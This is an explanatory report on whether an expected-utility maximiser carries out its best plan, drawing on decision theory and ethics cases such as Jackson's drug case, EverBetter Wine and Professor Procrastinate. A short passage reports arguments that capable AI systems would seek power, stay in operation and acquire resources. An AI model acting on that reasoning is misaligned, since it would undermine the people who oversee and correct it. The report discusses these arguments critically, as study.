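# Must an agent that maximises a fixed utility choose its best plan under uncertainty?

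## What it means to maximise a utility and for a plan to be best

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It uses a number for each possible outcome, measuring how much the agent wants it, and a probability for each outcome under each available act. An agent that chooses by seeking the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers is an expected utility maximiser, or maximiser for short. Economists use the theory to model how people choose, philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice, and some researchers use it to predict what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would do.

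People who use the theory often infer that an agent that maximises some utility will carry out the plan that is best by that utility. Whether this follows depends on what "maximises" and "best" mean, and both words are used in several ways.

### Utility, probability and expected utility

A utility function is a fixed assignment of numbers to outcomes, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not track money, pleasure or self-interest. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners simply has a utility function that ranks the gift above the dinners. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the outcome's utility times its probability if the agent does A:

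EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Theorists disagree about whether the probabilities are the agent's actual degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence supports. The rest of this report uses the third reading unless otherwise noted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella, even though leaving it has a 40% chance of producing the best possible outcome.

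The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a choice, but any other change to the utilities might.

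Most choices that matter are between plans rather than single acts. A plan is a course of action over time, including what to do after each possible observation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents the agent's situation as a tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes at the tips. A plan specifies what the agent does at every choice point, so it fixes a probability for each final outcome. Its expected utility is calculated with the same formula as in the umbrella example.

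### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences can supply the utilities, provided the preferences have a certain structure. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and laid down conditions that modern textbooks usually state as four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
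- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0 and below 1.

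Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement of the result. If preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω).

The function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

The umbrella example shows where such numbers come from. We set the utility of the worst outcome, wet, at 0 and that of the best, dry and free, at 10. To place the middle outcome, we find the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the walker would value the same as being dry and encumbered for sure. If that chance is one half, the middle outcome has utility 5. The second set of utilities belongs to a walker for whom the chance is one third. The actual chance of staying dry without the umbrella is 0.4, so the first walker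 would take the umbrella and the second would leave it behind.

So the utilities summarise preferences the agent already has. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it had these numbers inside it and calculated with them, whether or not it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Reality Condition" for the further claim that an agent that can be represented as a maximiser really is one. Several philosophers reject that claim, partly because anyone who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented, with different degrees of belief, as failing to maximise it.

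The theorem also does not establish that any particular agent satisfies the axioms. The usual argument that a capable agent would satisfy them is the money pump. An agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up where it started, but poorer. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. Bales (2023) adds in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has produced a money pump that works against agents who violate the continuity axiom. The nearest result is that such an agent would pay one penny to avoid a bad outcome however small its probability, which may seem odd but is not a guaranteed loss.

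### Utilities read off from behaviour

Any agent counts as a maximiser if we can watch what it does and then choose a utility function that ranks those actions highest. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives the general recipe. For any policy, let the utility of taking action a after history h be 1 if the policy takes a at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises this utility, even if it is the policy of a creature that only twitches.

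Even an agent that falls for a money pump can count as maximising a utility. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but if "an apple at time 1" and "an apple at time 3" count as different outcomes, a utility function can rank each purchase above what the agent gave up for it.

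Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the same point using causal models in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every possible act is a best act, so anything counts as an agent maximising it. That description can never be wrong, because it rules out no behaviour. To exclude such cases, they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose behaviour also changes in at least some cases where the mechanisms around it change.

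On this behavioural reading, "it chooses its best plan" is true by definition, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do next. For any next action, an observer can write down a utility function that fits both that action and everything the agent has done so far. The claim yields predictions only when something other than the behaviour to be predicted restricts the utilities. Bales notes that the probabilities need restricting too, since strange enough beliefs can make any act come out best. For example, if a system's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and its beliefs about chess are sensible, an observer can predict that it will not resign a winning position. The inference is worth testing if "maximises a fixed utility" means that the utility is settled in advance and the agent's choices could in principle have conflicted with it.

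### A doctor and three drugs

"Best" is ambiguous even when the utility is fixed. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes the best-known illustration, which the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug is very likely to relieve the condition without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

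In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) assigns numbers to the case and simplifies it by making the safe drug's effect certain. Here, X and Y are the two risky drugs.

| Prescription | Possible utilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 75 for certain | 75 |
| Drug X | 100 or −100, each with probability 0.5 | 0 |
| Drug Y | 100 or −100, each with probability 0.5 | 0 |
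| Nothing | −50 for certain | −50 |

If Jill is a maximiser, she prescribes the safe drug. She knows that it is not in fact the best prescription, because either X or Y would bring 100. Maximising therefore leads her to avoid the plan that is in fact best.

Drug X would have a higher expected utility than the safe drug only if its chance of being the cure rose above 87.5%, the point at which 100p − 100(1 − p) equals 75, so the result does not depend on the exact numbers. Jill lacks evidence, so more thinking would not help her. Suppose a blood test could identify the cure. The plan "test John, then prescribe whichever drug the test identifies" would have an expected utility of 100 minus the utility lost by testing, and Jill would choose it whenever that loss was less than 25.

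Moral philosophers disagree about which act is right in this case. G. E. Moore held that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should maximise actual value. Persson (2008), in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do*, reports that many people think Jackson's example shows that they should maximise expected value instead. But Mason names Feldman among those who insist that, in a case with the same structure, the right act is the one that is in fact best. We can predict what Jill does without resolving this dispute, because an agent that goes by expected utility gives John the safe drug whatever the correct account of rightness is.

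### Five senses of "best plan"

Real agents have limits besides missing evidence, and each gives "best" a different sense. Some invented additions to Jill's case separate these senses. Suppose X is the cure. Suppose also that two findings in journals Jill has read together imply that a combination of two common drugs would certainly bring 90, but she has never connected the findings. Because of a data-entry error, the clinic's software gives Y, the lethal drug, a score of 95. Jill also has forty patients to see, and the rule that would do the most good over the day is to prescribe the first drug listed in the official guideline. For John, that drug would bring 70.

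| Sense of "best plan" | What makes a plan best | John's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Best in fact | It has the highest utility, given how the world actually is | Drug X |
| Best in expectation | It has the highest expected utility, given the agent's evidence | The combination |
| Highest-scoring | The agent's evaluator gives it the highest score | Drug Y |
| Best among the plans considered | It has the highest expected utility of the plans the agent has thought of | The safe drug |
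| Chosen by the best program | The best program the agent could run selects it | The guideline drug |

It can be impossible to know which option is in fact best, and sometimes there may be no such fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns down a bet on a coin, which is then never tossed. Accepting might have led to a win or a loss, but there is no fact about which it would have been. The bet still has a definite expected utility.

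What is best in expectation depends on the agent's evidence, including its consequences that the agent has not worked out. So the combination counts as best in this sense even though Jill has never thought of it.

An evaluator is the part of an agent, or the outside judge, that gives each plan an estimated score. Some AI systems have one as a separate component. In the actor-critic design, which Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, a critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring by minimising its prediction error, and an actor learns to choose actions that maximise the predicted reward. Strictly, neither component maximises the reward itself, though the whole system can behave as if it did when the critic predicts well. When an evaluator errs, the highest-scoring plan may not have the highest expected utility, and picking the top score tends to favour overrated plans, an effect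 known as the optimizer's curse.

There are usually far more plans available than anyone considers. Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. In practice, Jill would have well over a million options once doses and combinations are counted. She could not list them all, let alone work out the expected utility of each, and might compare a few hundred at most.

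The last sense in the table ranks programs, or whole procedures for deciding, and a plan counts as best only because the top-ranked program selects it. Theorists call running that program bounded optimality. The guideline drug is worse for John than the safe drug, and Jill could see this if she stopped to compare them. But if a rule made her compare them for every patient, her other patients would lose more than John would gain.

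For an ideal agent, with unlimited computation that used no time or resources and no errors in evaluating its evidence, four of the five senses of "best" would coincide. It would consider every plan and score each at its true expected utility, and the best program it could run would pick the plan with the highest score (setting aside cases where others react to the agent's program rather than to its acts). The plan that is best in fact could still differ, because computation cannot replace missing evidence. An ideal Jill would find the combination and prescribe it, but she would still pass over X.

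### The inference and its assumptions

The argument can now be set out in three steps:

1. The agent maximises U.
2. Plan P is best by U.
3. So the agent will carry out P.

For an ideal agent the argument is valid when "best" means best in expectation and only one plan is best. Tarsney defines a maximiser as an agent that follows a strategy with at least as much expected utility as any other available. If P has strictly more expected utility than every alternative, then P is the only strategy that fits the definition, and the agent follows it. The proof is very short because premise (1) already contains most of the conclusion. It uses the following assumptions:

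- The utility is fixed independently of the behaviour that the argument is supposed to predict, and every plan has a well-defined expected utility.
- A best plan exists. Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, calls an option best when it is at least as good as every other option on the menu. By a result of the economist Amartya Sen, a complete ranking guarantees a best option on every finite menu exactly when it contains no cycles of strict preference. Expected utilities are numbers, so they meet this condition on any finite menu. An infinite menu may have no top.
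- The best plan is unique. If two plans tie, the argument supports only the conclusion that the agent will carry out one of the best plans.
- Both premises use the same probabilities, and these reflect the agent's evidence. A bystander who knows that X is the cure, and reasons from what the bystander knows, will wrongly predict that Jill prescribes X.
- The agent evaluates every available plan, without error and at no cost.
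- The agent continues to maximise the same utility at each later step, and nothing stops it from completing the plan.

The argument fails when "best" changes meaning between the premises. If Jill maximises expected utility and X is in fact the best treatment, it doesn't follow that she will prescribe X. Nor does it follow that she will prescribe the combination if she goes by the software's scores and the combination is best in expectation. Using "highest-scoring" throughout would keep the argument valid, but premise (1) would then be about an agent that follows its evaluator, which is different from maximising U.

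Weakening premise (1) also weakens the conclusion. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows that AI systems may be only approximate maximisers, which reliably reject an option only when another option beats it by more than a threshold λ. In the original drug case, the safe drug beats X by 75, so an observer can still rule out X if λ is 10 but not if λ is 80. When λ is 80, the observer can rule out only prescribing nothing, which falls 125 short.

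### Who relies on the inference, and who doubts it

In debates about AI, the inference supports the claim that very capable systems would seek power. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Joseph Carlsmith and others have argued the same about power in general. If the best plan under most utilities involves gaining power, a maximiser with an unknown utility will probably follow such a plan. Tarsney, who defends a limited version of this reasoning, calls the maximiser premise "undeniably a substantive assumption" and notes that it is standard in the AI safety literature.

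Some critics dispute premise (2). According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for most ends but doubts that power is one of them, and David Thorstad argues that the theorems about power-seeking do not support strong worries about catastrophe.

Others attack premise (1), and the case for it has gaps. Omohundro sketched an argument, later developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that advanced systems will behave as maximisers because they could otherwise be exploited. Bales replies that successful institutions tolerate exploitable preferences. For example, company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own are circular. He also points to the computation needed to satisfy the axioms, and Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. Bales still allows that pressure to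 build competent systems may push them closer to maximising. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues against Shah's conclusion, though the argument from exploitation remains in dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to the claim that all rational preferences fit expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. An agent that follows a rival theory could be rational by that theory's standard and still not choose the plan with the highest expected utility.

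## Problems with no best plan, and best plans the agent would not finish

Maximising a fixed utility does not always lead an agent to carry out the best plan, even if its calculations are perfect and use no time or other resources. There may be no best plan among those available, or the evidence may not determine an expected utility for every plan. The agent may also foresee that it would abandon the best plan halfway.

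### A wine that keeps improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints his puzzle about when its owner should drink it. Suppose the owner will live forever, doesn't mind waiting and has only one bottle. Whatever date she picks, a later one would have been better, so no date is best. If she waits for the best date, she will never drink the wine, which is the worst outcome open to her.

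The trouble doesn't depend on the wine's value growing without limit. Suppose an agent must name a whole number n, starting from 1, and option n has utility 1 − 1/n. Option 1 is worth 0, option 2 is worth 0.5, option 100 is worth 0.99, and no option is worth as much as 1. To prove that none of them is best, take any option n and subtract its utility from that of the next option:

(1 − 1/(n + 1)) − (1 − 1/n) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)) > 0

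Every option is therefore worse than its successor, so none is best. Picking the number at random does not help, because any lottery over the options has some expected utility v below 1, and choosing any n greater than 1/(1 − v) gives higher utility.

No plan here is best, so the second premise of the inference, "plan P is best by U", is false for every plan P. The first premise is also doubtful, because nothing an agent could do with this menu would make it a maximiser in Tarsney's sense.

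An agent with no best plan still has to act. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* describes a genie who offers a person any level of well-being they name. Roy Sorensen contends that the lack of a best option makes any choice irrational. Many others, including Pollock, find it obvious that the person may rationally name some very high level and stop there. On Sorensen's view, choosing option 2 and choosing option 1,000 are both irrational, although option 1,000 is nearly twice as good, so anyone advising the agent needs a standard that distinguishes them.

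"Good enough" supplies such a standard more easily in some problems than in others. With utilities of 1 − 1/n, an agent can decide how far below 1 it is willing to end up, and if it accepts a shortfall of 0.001, any number from 1,000 upwards will do. If the wine's value has no upper limit, there is no such limit for any date to come close to, so the owner must base her threshold on something other than the available dates.

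An agent that accepts every improvement it is offered will reach the best of finitely many options, but when there is always a better option, it can end up with the worst. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine a man in Purgatory who may spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven afterwards. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of the day, before he has had any of his days in Heaven, he gets the same offer again and accepts for the same reason. He keeps accepting and spends eternity in Hell. If he had stopped after n deals, he would have had n bad days and 2n good ones. There is no best n, but stopping after any number of deals is better than refusing from the start, and accepting every time is far worse.

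Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that problems like these arise in real planning. In his example, an office robot must deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices, and office 1 is easier to reach. Delivering to office 1 beats delivering to office 2. But "deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" beats merely delivering to office 1, and "deliver to office 1, then recharge" beats that. As long as another worthwhile goal remains, any given plan has a rival with a higher expected value. Pollock concludes that plans of limited scope almost never have an optimum. Since it would be absurd for the robot to adopt no plan, he infers that planning cannot be a search for the optimal plan.

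This argument has less force against an ideal agent than against the robot. Pollock grants that nobody can extend a "universal plan", which prescribes what to do for the rest of the agent's existence. He sets universal plans aside because no real agent could construct one. An ideal agent could, and if its life is finite, with finitely many possible acts and observations at each moment, there are finitely many universal plans and at least one is best. The robot example still shows that "the best plan" is undefined until we specify how much of the agent's activity the plan has to cover. Pollock's remedy is to merge everything the agent has decided on but not yet done into a "master plan", and to compare master plans by expected value.

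### May a rational agent turn down the best?

If every option has a better alternative, even a committed optimiser must choose one that is not the best. Michael Slote made the stronger claim that an agent may rationally choose a good enough option even when a better one is available. This is called "satisficing". Herbert Simon introduced the word for a way of saving thought and search, but Slote's agent saves neither by choosing the lesser option. On Slote's view, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe it in *Tough enough?*, a seller may rationally accept a large sum for a house even if the seller would prefer a higher price and could get it with no extra effort.

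*We Are Optimizers* simplifies the example. Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows all five, they all stay open, and he cares only about the price. If the first offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. Slote's view would permit Moe to take the fourth.

David Schmidtz raises the common objection that whatever makes the fifth offer better is also a reason to choose it. *We Are Optimizers* calls this question-begging, because satisficers deny that a better price always gives a better reason. It instead challenges Moe to justify accepting the fourth offer and refusing the third. If he says that the fourth pays more, consistency requires him to choose the fifth over the fourth. If he cites something besides money, such as friendship with the fourth buyer, then price was not all that mattered, and the fourth offer may be his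 best.

Moe could say that his threshold was $170,000 and give no further reason. Jitendranath doubts that anyone can set such a threshold without being arbitrary. Slote's defence is that justification depends on a person's outlook, so someone who believes moderation is a virtue has good reason to be satisfied with modest wealth. *We Are Optimizers* objects that if people are rational whenever they act on what they happen to find reasonable, rationality no longer provides any guidance on what to do.

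Many critics go further and hold that satisficers are optimisers in disguise. Patricia Greenspan gives the example of staying on the Italian Riviera when she could go to Rome, where she would be happier. *We Are Optimizers* assigns a value of 12 to a day in Rome and 10 to a day on the Riviera, with seven days of holiday left and a journey that would take one day and subtract 2 for hassle. Going to Rome then brings 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 and staying brings 7 × 10 = 70, so if she stays, she has still chosen one of her two best options. In Jitendranath's general version, the satisficer picks whichever option does best on the consideration "good enough".

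This reply succeeds too easily, because it fits the utility function to Moe's choice. We can turn him into a maximiser by giving utility 1 to every price of at least $170,000 and 0 to every lower one, but even that function doesn't predict his choice, since the fourth and fifth offers now tie. If his utility was fixed beforehand as the price, he fails to maximise it. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, accepts that rational choices maximise some kind of expectation of some kind of value, but points out that this leaves open which kind. An observer needs to know which kind to predict what Moe will do.

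Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people who take less than the best. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but gives some up because of a competing consideration, such as another person's rights. Suzy aims at a good-enough amount for its own sake and wants no more. Tucker thinks the usual examples, including Slote's, show at most that an agent may be like Mary or like Suzy, so they do not specifically support Suzy's approach. The wine example does not support it either, because the absence of a best option is itself a consideration that would lead someone like Mary to take less than she could. But he argues that the three main objections to Suzy's approach fail, and he calls the result "a kind of stalemate".

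If Slote's claim is true, a rational agent need not satisfy premise (1). Anyone who argues that an AI system or a person will carry out the best plan because the agent is rational would then also have to show that the agent maximises. The claim is not a counterexample to the inference, because Suzy is not a maximiser.

### When the evidence does not settle the probabilities

Calculating expected utilities requires probabilities, and sometimes there is too little evidence to assign them. Analysts speak of "deep uncertainty" when they can list the possibilities but cannot say which are more likely. Some theorists represent such evidence by the set of all probability functions that it does not rule out.

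In an invented example, a town must choose between two flood defences. Plan A is worth 100 if the coming winters are wet and 0 if they are dry, while plan B is worth 45 either way. The evidence shows only that the chance of wet winters is between 0.2 and 0.8. Plan A's expected utility could therefore be anything from 20 to 80, and it is higher than plan B's only if the chance is above 0.45. Even unlimited computation would not help the town, because the evidence doesn't determine which plan has the higher expected utility. The assumption that every plan has a well-defined expected utility fails here.

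Amartya Sen distinguished a best option from a "maximal" one, which is not worse than any other. If "better" means better on every probability that the evidence allows, both of the town's plans are maximal and neither is best. On the ever-better menus, no option is even maximal, because each is worse than some other. Sen thought that a rational agent may choose any maximal option. Jitendranath denies this and holds that an agent whose ranking has gaps of this sort faces a hard choice, in which no option has a rational justification.

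Some decision analysts recommend that the town use what Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, call robust satisficing. The agent decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it across the widest range of possible futures. For example, a person who wants a million dollars for retirement would look for the investment that reaches a million under the widest range of conditions, rather than the one with the highest expected return. Similarly, a student choosing a college for field biology cannot attach a meaningful probability to the best professor leaving, or to her own interests changing. But if one college has three suitable biologists and the other has one, she can see that the first will still serve her if a professor leaves. Schwartz and colleagues stress that, unlike Simon's satisficing, which he proposed because minds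 are limited, theirs would be right even for a mind without limits.

The main argument for the proposal is that the best plan under the agent's best-guess probabilities may be very bad under other probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed a method called Robust Decision Making to address this worry. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an application from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They simulated the policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured how far each policy fell short of the best one in each case. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and there were large enough gains from learning about new technologies or producing them on a larger scale.

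Defenders of expected utility reply that an agent who lacks firm probabilities should make the best estimate it can and maximise with that. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, advises, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". If the town's best guess is 0.5, plan A is worth 50 and the town should choose it. The inference then holds again, but which plan is best now depends on the guess. A second town with the same utilities and evidence but a best guess of 0.4 would value plan A at 40 and choose plan B.

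The table compares this advice with other rules for the town. The percentages are shares of the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility on a best guess of 0.5 | 50 | 45 | A |
| Has the higher expected utility on most of the range | 58% | 42% | A |
| Reaches an expected utility of 40 on most of the range | 67% | 100% | B |
| Reaches an expected utility of 50 on most of the range | 50% | 0% | A |

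The last two rows both use robust satisficing but give different results, so the outcome depends heavily on the target. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RAND literature on how small a shortfall must be to be acceptable.

A deeper objection is that robust satisficing relies on probabilities, which it is meant to do without. Calling 0.4 to 0.8 "67% of the range" gives equal weight to equal stretches of the range. If those weights are probabilities, the town can use them to average over the range, as Leonard Savage pointed out in a general form. The average here is 0.5, so the town has a definite probability, and with it plan A has the higher expected utility. A similar point applies to counting futures. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an early robustness rule in 1972, noted that it gives the same answers as treating all the possibilities as equally likely and maximising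 a utility of 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest.

Schwartz and colleagues answer that robustness measures how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, without assuming anything about how likely the errors are. If the best estimate is that the sea will rise by 1 centimetre per decade, an engineer can calculate, without assigning probabilities, how much more rise a sea wall would withstand. They also write that "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence", and deny that robustness is just one more good to add to the utility function, because confidence in an outcome is not part of the outcome.

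Mogensen and Thorstad offer a different defence. Weights on a set of probability functions are probabilities only if exactly one function in the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that no single function is correct when evidence is thin, and that the right response to such evidence is the whole set. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this defence does not cover rules that count possible futures, because exactly one future will come about.

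The objection also doesn't apply to some of the comparisons. With a target of 40, plan B succeeds in every case where plan A does and in others too, so B is more robust however the town weights the cases. The town needs weights only when each plan succeeds in some case where the other fails.

An agent could aim at a target, or it could choose the plan that is best on the largest part of the range, as in the second row of the table. Mogensen and Thorstad compare these two rules to voting systems, with each probability function as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters favour a combined climate policy and 40% favour a tax. If someone adds a second, slightly different combined policy, the 60% may divide evenly between the two, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people vote for every policy they find acceptable, so most supporters of one combined policy would also vote for the other, and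 the tax would not win in this way. This is a good reason to prefer aiming at a target to counting first places, but it does not affect Broome's advice.

A robust satisficer maximises the range of conditions under which its plan is good enough, rather than expected utility. This also differs from risk aversion, which can arise even when every probability is known. An observer who knows the town's utilities and all its evidence still cannot tell which plan it will choose without also knowing what rule it follows when the evidence does not settle the probabilities.

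### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose now that there is a best plan and every probability is known. Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to review a student's paper. Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter presented a well-known version in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the student is about to give the paper as a job talk. If Procrastinate accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate job. If she accepts but writes nothing, the student will get no job.

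Let these outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0, and let the chance that Procrastinate writes the review, if she accepts, be 0.3. Then:

EU(accept) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

EU(decline) = 5

The best plan is to accept and then write, which is worth 10. But Procrastinate can't write until later. Now she can only accept or decline, and accepting is worth 3. If she chooses by expected utility, she will decline, so she won't take even the first step of the best plan.

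This case violates the last assumption on the earlier list, that the agent keeps maximising the same utility and that nothing stops her from completing the plan. Once she has accepted, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. If she were certain to go on maximising this utility, and able to write, the chance of a review would be 1. Since the chance is only 0.3, something is likely to go wrong. In the usual version of the example the cause is her character, but ignorance or lack of skill would have the same effect. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) gave counterexamples to standard decision theory in which agents may be unable to perform an action, or even to try.

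Philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do. Possibilists say she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Actualists say she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting would. In a decision tree, the possibilist represents writing the review as a choice Procrastinate makes, while the actualist treats whether she would write it as a fact to predict when she is invited.

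The two camps usually mean different things by "available plan". For possibilists, a plan is available if the agent can take the first step now, will then be able to take the second, and so on to the end. Procrastinate can accept, and will then be able to write the review, so accepting and writing is available to her. Most actualists require more. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a plan "securable" if the agent could form an intention now that would lead her to carry out the whole plan. If no intention Procrastinate could form now would lead her to write the review, accepting and writing is not available to her in this sense, and declining is the best plan left.

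Jackson and Pargetter are an exception. They accept the broader sense of "available" and reach the actualist answer by valuing each act according to what would follow it. Oddly, their view implies that Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining is better than accepting, but also that she ought to accept and write, because doing both is better than declining. She cannot do everything she ought to do, and later actualists adopted the narrower sense partly to avoid this.

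Philosophers usually stipulate that Procrastinate would definitely not write the review, which makes accepting worth 0. Cohen and Timmerman think that there are only chances, not facts, about what a free agent would do later, and that she ought to perform whichever act open to her now has the highest expected value. With our numbers, Procrastinate should accept only if the chance of a review is above 0.5. This threshold depends on the stakes, so if declining were worth only 1, she should accept even at a chance of 0.3. Cohen and Timmerman make the same point with a doctor who can give a patient two injections but may not give the second. Beginning seems wrong if the first injection alone would kill a patient who could otherwise live with his illness, but right if the illness will kill him tomorrow anyway.

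Each of the traditional answers faces objections. Critics of possibilism say that it tells Procrastinate to accept, which will probably lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept and write, but also a conditional duty to decline if she is not going to write. Critics add that a friend who knew her well would advise her to decline. Feldman, himself a possibilist, answers that good advice can be false. Suppose a contrary child always does the opposite of what people tell him, and lives depend on his turning right. Nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. The main complaint against actualism is that it lets people escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. Timmerman has also defended a hybrid view, with a separate practical "ought" that accounts for the agent's failings and can recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse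 one later.

As with Jill, an observer can predict what Procrastinate will do without settling this dispute. The prediction goes wrong if the observer ranks the plans that possibilists count as available and then assumes she chooses among them. Today she can choose only whether to accept or decline, so she cannot choose "accept and write".

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who worked on the theory of rational choice over time, suggested a third answer. A resolute chooser adopts the plan it judges best at the start and later carries it out because it is the plan, without reconsidering at each step. A resolute Procrastinate accepts, resolves to write the review, and later writes it. On this view, a plan is available if the agent can commit to it and keeps its commitments.

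Whether she should accept depends on that last condition. If resolving would raise the chance of a review from 0.3 to 0.8, accepting becomes worth 8, and she should accept. An actualist would agree, since the plan would then be much closer to being securable. But the 0.3 may already take her firmest resolutions into account. In that case, resolute choice describes someone who keeps resolutions better than Procrastinate does, and it gives her no reason to accept.

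There is also a dispute about whether it is rational to stick to a plan that the agent would now prefer to drop. *We Are Optimizers* discusses a dieter called George, who plans not to snack and then feels tempted. The paper criticises Bass, who thinks that a strict demand for ordered preferences would require George to prefer each step of the plan when he has to take it, and so would rule out most plans that involve temptation. *We Are Optimizers* requires only that George prefer each step when he makes the plan, and it holds that the conflict is settled by his view of which desire he would rather act on.

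George and Procrastinate waver because their desires change or their will is weak. An agent with steady desires may also need resolve, as the owner of the EverBetter Wine does. Suppose she plans to drink it in year 50. When year 50 comes, waiting until year 51 would be better by her own utility function.

Foresight does not solve this problem. Suppose she correctly predicts what she will do in every later year, and drinks now only if that is at least as good as what waiting would bring. She won't drink in any year if she expects to drink in a later one, so there is at most one year in which she would drink. If there were one and she let it pass, she would then expect never to drink and would do better to drink at once, which contradicts there being only one such year. If there were none, she would also expect never to drink, and would again do better to drink at once. So she would depart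 from any plan for drinking the wine at some step.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from their man in Purgatory that the power to make binding commitments can save a perfectly rational agent from ruin, and the same lesson applies to the wine's owner. They do not think rationality itself requires her to stick to a plan, because people face decisions one at a time and decision theory requires only that each decision be rational. On their view, she needs something that binds her, such as a contract to open the bottle in year 50. A defender of resolute choice would say that having decided to open it then is enough. Either way, she drinks the wine only if in year 50 she passes up the better option of waiting another year.

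## Limits on computation and the best program an agent can run

Even an agent that calculates perfectly and at no cost may begin with an act that looks worse than the alternative, because some acts bring information that improves later choices. Suppose an agent has ten rounds on two slot machines, which decision theorists call "arms". The safe arm pays 0.5 every round. The unknown arm either pays 1 every round, which has probability 0.4, or never pays anything. For a single round the unknown arm is worth 0.4, so the safe arm looks better. But one trial reveals which kind of arm it is, and the agent can then play the better arm for the other nine rounds. Trying the unknown arm once is therefore worth

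0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 6.7

while playing only the safe arm is worth 5.

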